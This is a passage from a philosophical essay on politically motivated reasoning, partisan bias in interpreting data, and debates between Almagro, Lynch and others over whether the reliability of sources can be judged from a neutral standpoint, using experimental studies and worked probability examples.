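The bias appears to be real, and skill with numbers doesn't seem to make it worse, but it doesn't show up on every topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) had 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other such matters. The two parties did about equally well on all of them, even though these questions were bitterly political at the time.

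Partisan bias in interpreting data seems to depend a good deal on how easy the figures are to read. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for Islamic extremism. Participants did better when the correct answer fitted their ideology. In the first experiment, with 974 people, showing them the table again with an explanation of how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly. In a second experiment, including the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

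Gustafsson and colleagues think people fall back on what they already believe when the calculation takes too much effort. An earlier attempt to simplify the task had little effect on the bias, but it only enlarged the contrast between the numbers, so participants still had to work out the proportions. If this explanation is right, some of what looks like stubbornness is closer to guessing. For example, someone who thinks immigration raises crime and can't tell what a crime table shows would guess that it supports that view.

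### Motivation or prior belief

People can make that guess without wanting it to be true. If someone has good reason to think that immigration raises crime, they also have some reason to expect a crime table to show it. A person who wants a conclusion and a person who already had grounds for it can therefore react to evidence in the same way, which political scientists call the observational equivalence problem, or the identification problem.

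In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) gave a diverse national sample of 1,750 American adults a three-question test of whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious. One question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The correct answer is five cents, which 13 percent of participants gave. Everyone then read that psychologists believe the test measures how reflective and open-minded a person is. Some participants also read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others read that climate sceptics score higher.

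Participants rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of open-mindedness. Liberal Democrats rated it 0.86 points higher when told that sceptics had done badly than when told that they had done well. Conservative Republicans rated it 0.75 points higher when told that sceptics had done well. Kahan interprets this as people protecting their standing in their group, which can be in their interest even when the belief is false.

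Yet people with no such motive could give the same ratings. Suppose Julia has a credence of 0.8 that those who accept climate change are the more open-minded group. She thinks a valid test has a 0.9 chance of giving the more open-minded group higher scores, and that a worthless test is equally likely to favour either group. Then she hears that sceptics scored higher. The probability of that result, if the test is valid, is

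0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

If someone thinks the result had a probability of 0.26 if the test is valid and 0.5 if it is worthless, a credence of 0.5 that the test is valid should fall to 0.34. A sceptic with the opposite opinion about who is open-minded would put the first probability at 0.74, so the same credence should rise to 0.60. The two draw opposite conclusions about the test from the same result, though neither wants a particular conclusion. Whether their starting opinions are reasonable is a separate question.

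Kahan also found that participants who scored well on the test were more divided about its validity, which fits the idea that clever people are better at defending their side. But the effect was clear in only one of the two conditions. Among participants who heard that sceptics score higher, high scorers from opposite parties were 28 percentage points (±19) further apart than low scorers. In the other condition the difference was 8 points (±11), which is compatible with no difference.

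Researchers have tried several ways around the identification problem. The simplest is to measure people's prior beliefs and see whether party still makes a difference after accounting for them. Party and belief often match, but not always. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) cites a survey in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree, while 8 percent of moderate Democrats said it doesn't. When Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) accounted for prior beliefs, the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared. More reflective people relied more on their prior beliefs about the climate, and not on their party as such.

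If people use reasoning to defend their party, thinking more should make them side with it more. Bago and colleagues tested this by varying how much people could think. They asked Americans how far they agreed with six arguments about climate change, three for human-caused warming and three against. Some participants could take as long as they liked. Others had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which makes careful thought difficult. The participants with more time to think gave answers that fitted their own earlier beliefs about climate change more closely. Once the researchers took those beliefs into account, extra thinking did not increase the effect of party.

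In the table experiment, by contrast, party still mattered. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants what they thought about the policy before showing them the figures. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer fitted this prior belief, but still 8 points more likely when it suited their political identity. This looks like motivation, though a rough measure of prior belief will miss some of its influence, which may then appear as an effect of party.

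Subtracting the effect of people's prior beliefs can also correct too much, because it removes the effect of any motivated reasoning that produced those beliefs. For example, a woman may believe that gun control fails because she has spent years dismissing every study that supports it.

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to make prior beliefs about the topic irrelevant. Participants first answer a factual question with a number that they consider equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose Julia answers that crime rose 10 percent under a certain president. She then gets a message that the true figure is higher. The message comes from one of two sources, one always truthful and the other always wrong, and she doesn't know which.

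She thinks there is an even chance that the true figure is above 10, so by her estimate a truthful source and a false one are each 50% likely to say "higher". Whatever her politics, she can't learn from the message which source sent it. If she thought beforehand that the source was as likely to be truthful as false, she should still think so. But Thaler's participants tended to put more trust in messages that suited their party, on subjects including immigration, crime, racial discrimination and gun laws. This is some of the clearest evidence that motivation itself affects how people judge political news.

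The design depends on people giving a number that they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. If Julia says 10 but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the figure is higher, she should be 60 percent confident that a source saying "higher" is the truthful one.

Andrew Little, a political scientist, has shown why experiments that only track how people change their minds can miss motivated reasoning altogether. Suppose a man's evidence supports even odds that his party's leader is innocent of taking bribes, but his wish for the leader to be innocent doubles those odds in his mind, to 2 to 1. He then reads a report that should halve the odds. If his wish is as strong as before, he ends up at even odds, when his evidence supports 1 to 2. An unbiased man who started at 2 to 1 would have reported the same change.

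This limits what follows from Coppock's finding. People can revise their beliefs in the right direction and by the right amount, yet still hold beliefs they would not hold if they had no stake in the matter. The same point helps explain why Thaler's experiment is useful. If Julia's wish had affected only the number she chose, it would not have affected how she judged the message. Participants favoured congenial messages, which suggests that their wishes also affect how they judge new information.

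A related dispute is about whom people trust. In a study by Kahan and colleagues that van Doorn describes, participants were more likely to count a well-qualified scientist as an expert on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control if the scientist agreed with the prevailing view in the participants' own cultural group. In another study, Christians and atheists agreed about various sayings until they learned which ones came from the Bible. Van Doorn's defence of trusting one's own side could apply to both reactions, but neither study measured why people trusted the source, so it's unclear whether it does.

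### Left and right

Liberals and conservatives showed similar levels of bias in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), in which Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. People judged the same information in two versions, one that suited their side and one that didn't, such as a study with its result reversed. Bias is the difference between the two judgments. Expressed as a correlation, it averaged 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kahan's figures of 0.86 and 0.75 points are similarly close.

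Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* that this conclusion doesn't follow. In their view, researchers had chosen issues and materials for other purposes, and in ways that tended to hide differences between left and right. They also argued that the measured "bias" needn't be irrational, and that speaking of bias makes little sense without a standard of accuracy.

Their second objection is the stronger one. Suppose Irene, who knows from the official count that border crossings fell, reads two versions of a study and marks down the one that says they rose. Pablo, who believes they rose because a friend said so, marks down the other version by the same amount. They get the same bias score, even though Irene has good reason to be suspicious of the version she marks down and Pablo has hardly any. Ditto's method measures how strongly people favour their side, but not whether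 they have good grounds for it.

Baron and Jost also think that open-mindedness and similar intellectual virtues are more common among American liberals. Kahan found no clear sign of this on the reflection test. Self-described liberals averaged 0.75 correct answers out of three and conservatives 0.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Republicans did slightly better than Democrats, averaging 0.66 against 0.52. Two earlier studies had found that conservatives scored slightly lower, but neither had a representative sample. A test of three puzzles is also a narrow measure of open-mindedness.

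People who reason in the same way can differ in how often they are right. McKenna's *Asymmetrical Irrationality* examines the thesis that one political side generally has rational views on political issues and politicized science while the other generally has irrational ones. Many psychologists reject this thesis, though they grant that climate denial is mostly found on the right. They say that both sides use the same mental shortcuts, which happen to lead one side to accept the science and the other to reject it.

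McKenna finds two gaps in this defence. One is that two groups can share a bias to different degrees. In some studies, conservatives' doubts about climate change were stronger than liberals' doubts about nuclear safety. If party loyalty influences beliefs more on one side, that side's beliefs may be less rational even though both sides are biased. The meta-analysis is evidence against a large average difference in bias, but not necessarily against large differences on particular issues.

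The other gap is about what "rational" means. McKenna imagines a conservative who thinks crime is rising and a liberal who thinks it is falling, each of whom has listened to people on their own side. The philosopher Regina Rini argues that relying on one's own side can be reasonable when a question has a moral or political element. She thinks the question of crime rates has one, because somebody has to decide what counts as a crime and how to measure it. Levy adds that people on all sides filter their sources in much the same way, but that liberals are "epistemically luckier" because the sources they accept include more genuine experts on the climate.

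Catriona and Laurie may therefore be equally rational on an internalist standard, which considers only what a person can recognize from their own point of view. An externalist standard also counts facts beyond their view, such as whether their sources are usually right about crime. This is close to the distinction between subjective and objective justification that Lynch relies on. But the side with the more accurate beliefs doesn't automatically meet the externalist standard. On one version of it, a belief fails if the person would still hold it even if it were false. McKenna thinks it plausible that a typical liberal would go on believing in climate change even if it were a myth, because the belief fits their politics, in which case their belief is true but fails this standard.

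The test may be too harsh, because its result depends on how we imagine the myth. If temperatures had never risen, the scientists whom liberals trust would probably have said so, and liberals would have believed them. If the scientific establishment repeated the myth, almost anyone who relies on experts would be fooled.

Recent work on misinformation gives more direct evidence about accuracy, at least in what people share online. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Users who favoured Trump shared far more links to low-quality news sites than those who favoured Joe Biden. Because professional fact-checkers may lean left, the researchers also had ordinary people rate the sites, in groups split equally between Democrats and Republicans and in groups of only Republicans. The difference remained under both sets of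 ratings. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets that together covered 16 countries.

Thomas Renault, Mosleh and David Rand (2025) used judgments from Community Notes, a system on the same platform (now called X) in which users propose corrections to posts. A note normally appears only if people who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. Posts by Republicans received notes marking them as misleading 2.3 times as often as posts by Democrats, and the researchers did not find that Republican users outnumbered Democratic users by enough to explain the difference.

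The two studies make it hard to attribute the whole difference to biased judges. The figures suggest that equal bias in the laboratory is compatible with unequal accuracy outside it, as one would expect if the sides draw on sources of different quality. But the studies don't show that the average Republican has more false beliefs than the average Democrat, let alone that this holds in Spain. People who post a lot about politics are unusual, and they may share a story without believing it, because it is amusing or damages an opponent. A link to a low-quality site can also lead to a true report.

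Some differences in reasoning don't follow party lines. McKenna discusses a 2017 study in which Kahan and colleagues measured science curiosity, a tendency to seek out scientific information for pleasure. People who scored high on it had more accurate views of risks such as global warming, whatever their ideology, and were more willing to read things that contradicted their politics. It was only one study, but it suggests that comparing parties is sometimes the wrong way to find out who reasons well.

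### Whether being human is a defence

The studies support part of Almagro's remark that motivated reasoning "is simply human reasoning". They find bias on both sides, and it seems to be about as strong in people who are good with numbers as in people who are not. These results fit his account of his family better than an account in which only his relatives were biased.

But something can be universal and still be a fault. Everyone misjudges distances in fog, and nobody concludes that distances judged in fog are well judged. J. Adam Carter and Robin McKenna draw nearly the opposite lesson from Almagro's in *Skepticism Motivated* (2020). They argue that politically motivated reasoning gives us grounds for scepticism about beliefs that we would otherwise take to be justified. A simple form of the worry goes like this:

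1. A person's political identity often affects what they conclude from evidence.
2. Their political identity is no guide to whether the conclusion is true.
3. So a conclusion that they reached in this way is less likely to be true than it seems to them.
4. Once they know this, they have a reason to be less confident.

Rini would object to step 2 for questions that involve values, and van Doorn would add that belonging to a group can give people relevant knowledge, as it does for the man the police keep stopping. But step 2 is hard to deny when the question is what a table of figures shows.

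How much confidence a person should lose depends on the size of the effect, which is something the experiments can help with. In a study of the effects of taking in refugees by Lind and colleagues, which Gustafsson and colleagues cite, 69.3 percent of participants read the table correctly when the answer suited their beliefs and 50.5 percent when it didn't. Imagine a voter, Elena, who reads tables with exactly these success rates. She sees 2,000 of them, half of which support her side:

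| | Table supports her side | Table counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks it supports her side | 693 | 495 |
| She thinks it counts against it | 307 | 505 |

She is right 58 percent of the time (693 out of 1,188) when she concludes that a table supports her side, and 62 percent of the time (505 out of 812) when she concludes that it counts against her side. Her unwelcome conclusions are slightly more trustworthy because she is less inclined to reach them by mistake.

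Both figures are low mainly because Elena finds the arithmetic hard. She reads 60 percent of all the tables correctly. If she made just as many mistakes but had no preference for her own side, her welcome and unwelcome conclusions would each be right 60 percent of the time. Her bias therefore lowers the accuracy of her welcome conclusions by only about two percentage points.

Her bias does more harm when she looks back over everything she has read. She thinks 1,188 of the tables supported her side, when only 1,000 did. Careless mistakes in both directions would mostly have cancelled out, but hers tend to favor her side. A biased reader on the other side would remember about 1,188 of the same tables supporting his view, so both could feel that the research is on their side.

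By the objective standard, Carter and McKenna raise a legitimate worry that Almagro's remark doesn't resolve. A method that does no better than chance on unwelcome evidence is a poor one, even if everybody uses it. But their worry doesn't support scepticism about all political beliefs, because the bias was much smaller when Gustafsson and colleagues put percentages in the table, and it was absent from the tables about COVID-19. A belief that someone got from a clear official count is less exposed to the bias than one they pieced together from hundreds of confusing reports.

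The subjective standard is more lenient toward Elena. Like Marta, she has support from the evidence as she understands it, though not from what the tables show. But if she learns about these experiments, they become part of her evidence and give her a reason to recheck the tables she liked, not only the ones she disliked.

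## Whether reliability can be judged without taking a side

Elena's score of 60 percent depends on an answer key, which someone made by working out what each table showed. Few people on either side would object to the key, since it is only arithmetic. Political narratives rarely have such a key. To answer Lynch's question about whose narrative reliable methods support, someone has to decide which methods are reliable, and Almagro thinks people can only decide this from a perspective.

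### Almagro's reply to Lynch

Almagro agrees with Lynch that some methods of inquiry are objectively better than others. His reply is about what people are doing when they say so:

1. To be subjective is to depend in some way on subjects, meaning people who perceive, feel and judge. Something can be subjective in this sense and still be objective.
2. People can recognize some objective facts only from certain social positions.
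3. People also judge which methods are reliable from a perspective, and those with different perspectives may choose different methods.
4. So a person who calls a narrative reasonable from its holder's perspective but "objectively" unreasonable is really saying that the holder's perspective is the wrong one.
5. Which perspective is better is a normative question, about how people ought to judge, and the facts alone may not settle it.

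Suppose Almagro told his relatives that their view of immigration made sense given what they had heard but was objectively unreasonable. By his own account, he would be telling them that their perspective on immigration is not the right one, and they could tell him the same about his.

Step 4 doesn't fit every case. The woman whose newspaper had a new owner agrees with her critics about what makes a newspaper good. If they told her that the owner was inventing crime stories, she would conclude by her own standards that the paper was unreliable. She lacks information, and "the wrong perspective" doesn't describe that well. The phrase fits better if she learns how the paper gets its stories and still considers it the best guide to crime.

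### Crary, standpoint epistemology and Field

Almagro takes step 1 from the philosopher Alice Crary. In *Objectivity*, Crary (2019) counts something as objective if anyone who fails to notice it is missing something, whatever their culture or temperament. She counts a quality as subjective if we can't explain what it is without mentioning how it affects subjects. Some subjective qualities are trivial. If a child laughs at a sudden movement, the movement may be amusing only in the sense that it amused that child. Colours are more substantial. To be green is to be the kind of thing that looks green, in suitable conditions, to a person with the right kind of eyesight. Colours are therefore subjective by Crary's definition, but they are also objective, because a driver who mistakes a red traffic light for a green one has missed something.

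Crary's opponents include Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams, who exclude everything that depends on subjects from the objective world. They think we get closer to reality by setting aside what comes from our own makeup, much as someone judging the shape of a table allows for the angle they see it from. Crary replies that we can't set all of it aside, even in arithmetic. She uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to write the even numbers, writes them correctly up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The first 500 numbers fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4". The pupil's behaviour so far could never prove that she had understood, so Crary thinks understanding a rule must involve the pupil's own sense of what counts as continuing correctly.

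This doesn't make the next even number after 1,000 a matter of opinion. Crary wants a "wider" conception of objectivity that includes some things that depend on subjects, and Provost and Crary (2022) discuss its use in feminist theory. Almagro can fairly cite her against the idea that being objective means having no point of view. But her examples don't support the idea that the facts differ between sides, since the traffic light is red for everyone.

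Step 2 comes from standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their place in society. Almagro's example is sexual harassment, which he thinks people can properly recognize only from a certain perspective. A manager might make remarks to a young employee that each sound harmless. A woman who once had a boss like him notices the pattern, while her male colleagues see only a friendly man. A standpoint theorist will say the colleagues are missing something, which can be true only if the harassment is there whether or not they notice it. If it existed only from the woman's perspective, they would be missing nothing. So the example supports the claim that discovering a fact can depend on perspective, but it counts against the idea that the fact itself does.

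Almagro takes from Hartry Field the point that some perspectives are better than others for particular purposes. In *Epistemology without metaphysics*, Field (2009) denies that epistemic norms, roughly the policies by which people form beliefs, can be correct or incorrect in any straightforward sense. He thinks norms can still be better or worse, but only relative to a goal, and he doubts that there is a best norm.

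The reader with two independent outlets, each right 90 percent of the time, shows how this could work. Out of 100 questions, trusting one outlet gives her 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones, while believing only what both agree on gives her 81 true beliefs and 1 false one. Suppose a true belief earns one point and a false one costs *c* points:

one outlet: 90 − 10*c*

both outlets: 81 − *c*

The scores are equal when *c* is 1. A juror, for whom a mistake is much worse than staying undecided, should use the cautious method. Someone in a pub quiz who loses nothing by answering wrongly should trust one outlet. Which method is better depends on the goal, but the goal doesn't change how many beliefs of each kind the methods produce. Tossing a coin scores 50 − 50*c*, which is worse than trusting one outlet whatever the value of *c*.

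Almagro denies that his view is "a naive relativism" because he doesn't consider all perspectives equally good. Field similarly objects to critics who move from "no norm is more correct than another" to "all norms are equally good", but he also says that his view combines elements of relativism and expressivism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* explains, a relativist thinks that a claim like "this belief is justified" can be true, though only in a relative way, while an expressivist thinks that it expresses an attitude. Almagro calls judgments of justification "evaluative in nature", which sounds closer to expressivism. Almagro can fairly deny that all perspectives are equally good, but Field's view is partly relativist, so it is awkward support for someone who wants to avoid relativism altogether.

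### From judging reliability to being reliable

Suppose two people check the same 200 crime reports from one newspaper. A loyal reader marks 180 of them correct, and a reader who detests the paper marks 120 correct. If 150 of the reports are accurate, the paper's success rate is 75 percent. The readers' perspectives may explain their different counts, but they don't affect which crimes took place, so the rate would be the same if nobody had checked.

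So reliability needn't depend on a perspective just because people judge it from one. The depth of a lake, for example, doesn't depend on who is guessing it. Almagro may not disagree. He calls Lynch's observations "subjective" because people with different perspectives may regard different methods as reliable, which is a point about their judgments. If he means no more than that, Lynch can agree. Lynch defines objective justification by methods that are *in fact* reliable, and his definition doesn't require that anyone be able to identify those methods without a perspective.

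Lynch had earlier argued against Richard Rorty's bolder view that truth can't be the goal of inquiry. Rorty's reason was that we never know for sure that we have reached the truth, whereas we can know that everybody agrees. In *Truth and Freedom*, Lynch answers that it is also hard to find out whether everybody agrees, and that we keep listening for new objections because some of them might turn out to be right. Almagro, too, wants people's views about which facts matter to stay open to revision. One good reason to revise our opinion of a newspaper is that we may be wrong about how often its reports are true.

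Almagro has a better answer available, which is that calling a source reliable involves more than counting. Suppose everyone accepts these success rates for three outlets:

| Outlet | Street crime | Police misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 85% |
| C | 40% | 30% |

Which outlet is most reliable on crime depends on how much weight a reader gives each subject. A ranks first if street crime gets more than about 56 percent of the weight, and B ranks first if it gets less. A woman who is afraid to walk home at night and a man whom the police keep stopping may reasonably choose different weights, and they could not settle whose weights are right by checking facts.

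Values affect the choice of weights, as Almagro says. But two people with different values can still agree on every number in the table, and outlet C comes last whatever weights they choose. Almagro's point therefore helps a partisan whose sources are good on the subjects he cares about, but not Tomás, whose sources got their story from a press office that makes things up.

Reliability is hardest to judge without taking a side when the claims are evaluative. To score a commentator on which remarks amounted to harassment, or which newcomers were a "threat", somebody has to decide the correct answer in each case, and people with different values would decide differently.

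### The scientist before the Senate

Villanueva is concerned more with the consequences of Almagro's position than with its logic. He quotes a case from Lynch's 2025 book *On Truth in Politics*. A climate scientist tells a Senate hearing that climate change is real and that she is only stating what the evidence shows. A senator accuses her of "playing politics". Lynch thinks the senator is wrong, because although the scientist's statement will affect a political debate, she needn't have made it for political reasons, and its truth depends only on the climate.

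How can she get people to hear her as a scientist and not as a partisan? Villanueva thinks that Almagro can't give her a good answer because of three commitments in his book:

- People use language both to describe and to evaluate, and these uses differ. Almagro relies on this to explain how speakers spread hostile attitudes through statements that sound purely factual.
- Neutrality is a myth. There is no standpoint from which a person can assess an issue in a way that should convince everyone.
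- Philosophers should judge a theory partly by whether it helps people to detect and resist injustice. Villanueva and others call this the political turn.

The distinction between describing and evaluating fits well with the rejection of neutrality. Together they help explain why the "science" of race can persuade people, since its defenders present a prejudice as something any rational person would accept. The conflict arises when Villanueva adds the political turn. If the scientist can protect her testimony only by defending it as neutral, then a theory on which neutrality is a myth leaves her unable to protect it. By a standard that Almagro accepts, that theory is then worse than one that lets her claim neutrality.

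Villanueva thinks the same could happen to research that Almagro's book relies on. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Hugo Mercier defends people's ability to decide whom to trust. In a February 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, Martin Gurri, a former CIA officer, argued that the wise American public had chosen Donald Trump and that Trump should therefore have special leeway. He then recommended Mercier's book. Almagro replies that Gurri's side has misread Mercier, because people can avoid being irrational without being especially smart. This reply seems right, and it requires no claim about neutrality.

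Villanueva's argument depends on the word "only", since the scientist may have some other defence. Even if she has none, the argument shows that neutrality would be useful, not that it exists. Villanueva gives a separate reason to believe it exists, using the case of childhood lead poisoning in France. He grants that the "safe" level of lead may depend on which effects people are willing to accept. But he thinks that whether African families' cooking pots were the same as everyone else's does not depend on who is assessing it.

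### How Almagro answers Villanueva

Almagro thinks the scientist should defend her claim as descriptive rather than neutral. He compares "Abortion should always be legal", which is tied to an ideology from the start, with "Abortion is legal in this country", which can become partisan only through how people use it. "Climate change is real" is like the second statement, so the scientist can insist that her claim is a true description.

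This gives the witness most of what she needs, because the senator was suggesting that politics had shaped her testimony. But Almagro adds that descriptive claims also depend on perspectives, though perhaps in a more stable and widely shared way. He also thinks no neutral facts can settle whether a given claim is descriptive. The senator could then reply that her claim looks descriptive only to people who share her politics. The witness would presumably point to the thermometers and add that they would show the same temperatures if the senator had installed them.

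David Beaver and Jason Stanley's *The Politics of Language* suggests another way out, which Almagro considers. They hold that the meaning of every claim, even one about the weather, is relative to an ideology, but that there can still be a fact of the matter about whether the claim is true. Suppose people in a hot city call it a heatwave when the temperature passes 40 degrees, and people in a cool city do so when it passes 28. If it is 35 degrees in both cities, "this is a heatwave" is false in the hot city and true in the cool one. The two communities mean different things by "heatwave", but under either meaning, people can check the claim with a thermometer.

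Almagro thinks this might commit him to neutrality in a minimal sense, and he decides he doesn't have to accept that commitment. But Lynch requires only minimal neutrality. If the truth of each belief depends only on the world once its meaning is clear, then the share of a method's beliefs that are true also depends only on the world once their meanings are clear.

Almagro also doubts that claiming neutrality would work. He expects people in a polarized setting to resist almost anything from the other side, however the speaker presents it. He may be right, but whether people will listen to the scientist is a separate question from whether she is right. He allows that it may sometimes be useful to "construct a neutral narrative" while holding, in theory, that neutrality doesn't exist. This would be risky advice for the scientist, because the senator could fairly complain if she called her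 testimony neutral while believing that no testimony is.

Almagro makes his largest concession when he writes about his grandfather's violence. His grandfather knocked Almagro's father unconscious with a branch when the boy was five, and two years later threw an axe at him for failing to find a tool, which left a mark he still has on his back. Almagro wants to call his aunt's talk of education and respect in those days false from any perspective, but then he wonders what he is claiming. He concludes that he is rejecting every perspective from which such violence counts as education, and that people can see this from "the right one".

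That perspective may be right because people who have it can see the violence for what it was. In that case the violence was never education, and the perspective only explains who notices this. Or the violence may fail to be education only *because* people with the right perspective say so. Almagro would then need some other way of telling which perspective is right, and his aunt could claim that hers is. His refusal even to consider her perspective makes more sense if the violence was never education. Since "respect" is an evaluative word, he also seems to want some evaluations, as well as some descriptions, to hold regardless of anyone's perspective.

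### When people disagree about basic principles

The scientist and the senator presumably both trust thermometers, but the problem is harder when people reject each other's ways of checking. Lynch uses the term "epistemic principle" for any principle about what it is rational to believe, such as that sense perception is a reliable way to learn about the world. A principle is fundamental if every defence of it eventually assumes it.

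According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston argued that we face this problem with all our basic sources of belief, because nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without at some point relying on that same source. Roxanne, who tested her fuel gauge by reading it, could have used a dipstick instead. But she could not test perception as a whole this way, because she would have to look at the dipstick.

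Lynch builds what he calls the Challenge Argument on this:

1. To defend a fundamental principle against someone who challenges it, a person must give a reason that the challenger could recognize as one.
2. Only circular arguments can show that a fundamental principle is true.
3. A circular argument gives no such reason to someone who doubts the method in question.
4. So nobody can defend a fundamental principle against a challenge by giving evidence that it is true.

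The conclusion is about defending principles to other people, and Lynch stresses that we might still know which principles are true. According to Lynch and Silva (2016), Alston thought that a circular argument could justify a belief, but also that there was some desirable status that such arguments could not give to beliefs about our basic sources. By the objective standard, then, a person can be justified and still have no argument that would persuade an opponent.

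Some circular checks are more informative than Roxanne's, which could not have shown that her gauge was wrong. A man who remembers putting his keys in a drawer and then finds the drawer empty has some evidence that his memory was mistaken. He uses his eyes to test his memory here, and at other times he uses his memory to test his eyes, but either test can reveal an error.

The Challenge Argument also makes it hard to see how anyone could rationally change their fundamental principles. Lynch imagines Descartes adopting a new principle on a Tuesday. Descartes can't give a reason for it that he would have accepted on Monday, so he can't see his change of mind as rational. Field believes such changes can be rational, and *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* defends a view that allows fundamental revision even in how people use deduction and perception.

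Philosophers call disagreements at this level "deep disagreements". Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, gives the example of Mia, a creationist who treats the Bible as evidence about how life began, and Pia, an atheist who doesn't. Conciliatory and steadfast views both have defenders here too, but many followers of Wittgenstein think evidence can't count for or against principles about what counts as evidence.

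Nothing in Almagro's story suggests that his family's disagreement is as deep as Mia and Pia's. He and his relatives presumably trust their eyes and memories equally, but differ over which broadcasters and politicians to believe. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, points out that many people who reject a scientific consensus aren't rejecting science. Creationists and vaccine opponents often argue from what they regard as evidence, and think science is on their side. Bellolio still thinks citizens can differ in what they count as reliable knowledge, and cites Robert Talisse's observation that many popular doctrines put loyalty or obedience above the search for truth.

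### Lynch's method game

Such questions matter in practice, although *How can we justify science?* (2012), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, called an exchange about them between Lynch and the physicist Alan Sokal "pretty useless". Schools have to decide whether to teach creationism, and some parents will ask why scientists' methods should take priority over scripture. Lynch answers with practical reasons in his book *In Praise of Reason* (2012).

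*In Praise of Reason* asks readers to play a game, which Whitcomb describes in a review of the book. You are about to move to a world that looks much like this one, where people's minds work much like ours, but you don't know which ways of forming beliefs are reliable there. You have to choose the methods that its schools will teach and its governments will fund, and you want to do well for yourself. Machuca (2013), in another review, adds that you don't know what your social position will be either.

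Lynch thinks you would choose methods that people use naturally, that others can double-check, that whole groups can judge, that give similar results in similar cases, and that work on many kinds of problem. *Choosing epistemic methods a Rawlsian game* (2013) quotes an earlier version, which favours methods that are "repeatable, adaptable, public, and widespread". Observation and logical inference have these features. If officials settled public questions by consulting a sacred text in private, powerful people could use their reading of it to control you, and you could not check that reading.

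Whitcomb doubts that everyone would choose this way. Players keep their values during the game, so a devout player might prefer scripture out of respect for God, even without knowing whether it is reliable. Some absurd methods also have most of the features on Lynch's list. For example, anyone can repeat and double-check the method of believing every proposition, and can apply it to any problem. Lynch could answer that an open method at least makes its failures easy to see, since a person who believes everything will expect both rain and no rain on the same afternoon. But recognizing this failure requires observation and logic, the methods Lynch was trying to defend.

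Machuca objects that practical reasons don't settle the original dispute over whether the methods lead to the truth. Lynch replies that committing to a principle means treating its method as reliable and, for the time being, not questioning that. A good practical reason to commit would then also make it rational to hold the beliefs the method produces. Machuca answers that a person could follow the method without believing it is reliable. Similarly, a juror can disregard testimony that the judge has excluded and still think it was true.

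Machuca has the stronger argument about what to believe, but the game still gives a good reason to want certain institutions. Someone who doesn't know which party will be in power has an interest in a statistics office whose figures outsiders can check, whatever they think of its latest report. In his comment on Almagro, Lynch is likewise more concerned with whether a society protects reliable practices in its courts, schools and universities than with whether particular people use them.

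### Checks that both sides accept

Almagro and his relatives already share some methods in the actual world. They count change the same way, and they can all tell whether a building is open or shut. Ranalli notes that even a Christian and a naturalist may agree that perception is reliable and that physical objects exist.

A standard is neutral between two people if both accept it and it doesn't favour either one's answer in advance. Counting and looking can therefore be neutral even if, as Crary argues, subjects contribute something even to arithmetic, so that both methods depend on a perspective.

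Prediction is useful here because nobody has to accept an opponent's method in order to test it. Suppose two cousins in Ceuta each write down how likely they think ten events are, such as a new reception centre opening by June. They choose only events that both will be able to see. One cousin gives every event a probability of 0.9, the other gives every event 0.6, and five of the ten happen. The average squared distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, comes to:

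| Forecast for every event | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |

The more cautious cousin did better, though no better than someone who had said "fifty-fifty" every time. The cousins can learn this without commenting on each other's favourite radio station. Ten events are too few to prove much, and few people would keep estimating the odds for a hundred.

Counting and measuring can end a disagreement only if people agree on what to count or measure. If 800 people try to cross a border once and 200 people try three times, there are 1,000 people and 1,400 attempts. A narrator who says 1,000 and a narrator who says 1,400 may both have counted correctly, and they can find this out by asking each other what they counted.

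Trust is a bigger obstacle. The cousins may agree about how to count and still disagree about whether the border police have faked the official figures. Sometimes they can get around this by having people from both sides count together, much as rival parties send representatives to watch officials count votes. But hardly anyone can help measure the temperature of the oceans. People have to rely on others for most of what they believe about the climate, so they must again decide whom to trust.

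Agreement on how to check reliability doesn't prove that the check is good. In Goldman's example of a society that approves of astrology, two people could settle all their disputes by astrology and be wrong every time. An advantage of using predictions as the check is that both sides can see when one fails, although Goldman's astrologers would explain the failure away.

These checks work best on claims like "crossings rose last year". They are less decisive about causes, because rival causal stories can fit the same figures, and their predictions may differ only if the policy changes. They can't show how to weigh street crime against police misconduct, or how many immigrants Spain ought to admit. A relative of Almagro's could accept the same figures and trust the same methods as he does, and still vote to admit fewer immigrants.

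## Justified, excused or at fault

Counting and prediction help only people who can use them. Tomás's five sources had all copied one press office, but he reasoned sensibly and may have been blameless, as Goldman's weak justification requires. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief like his is justified, or unjustified but excused.

### The new evil demon problem

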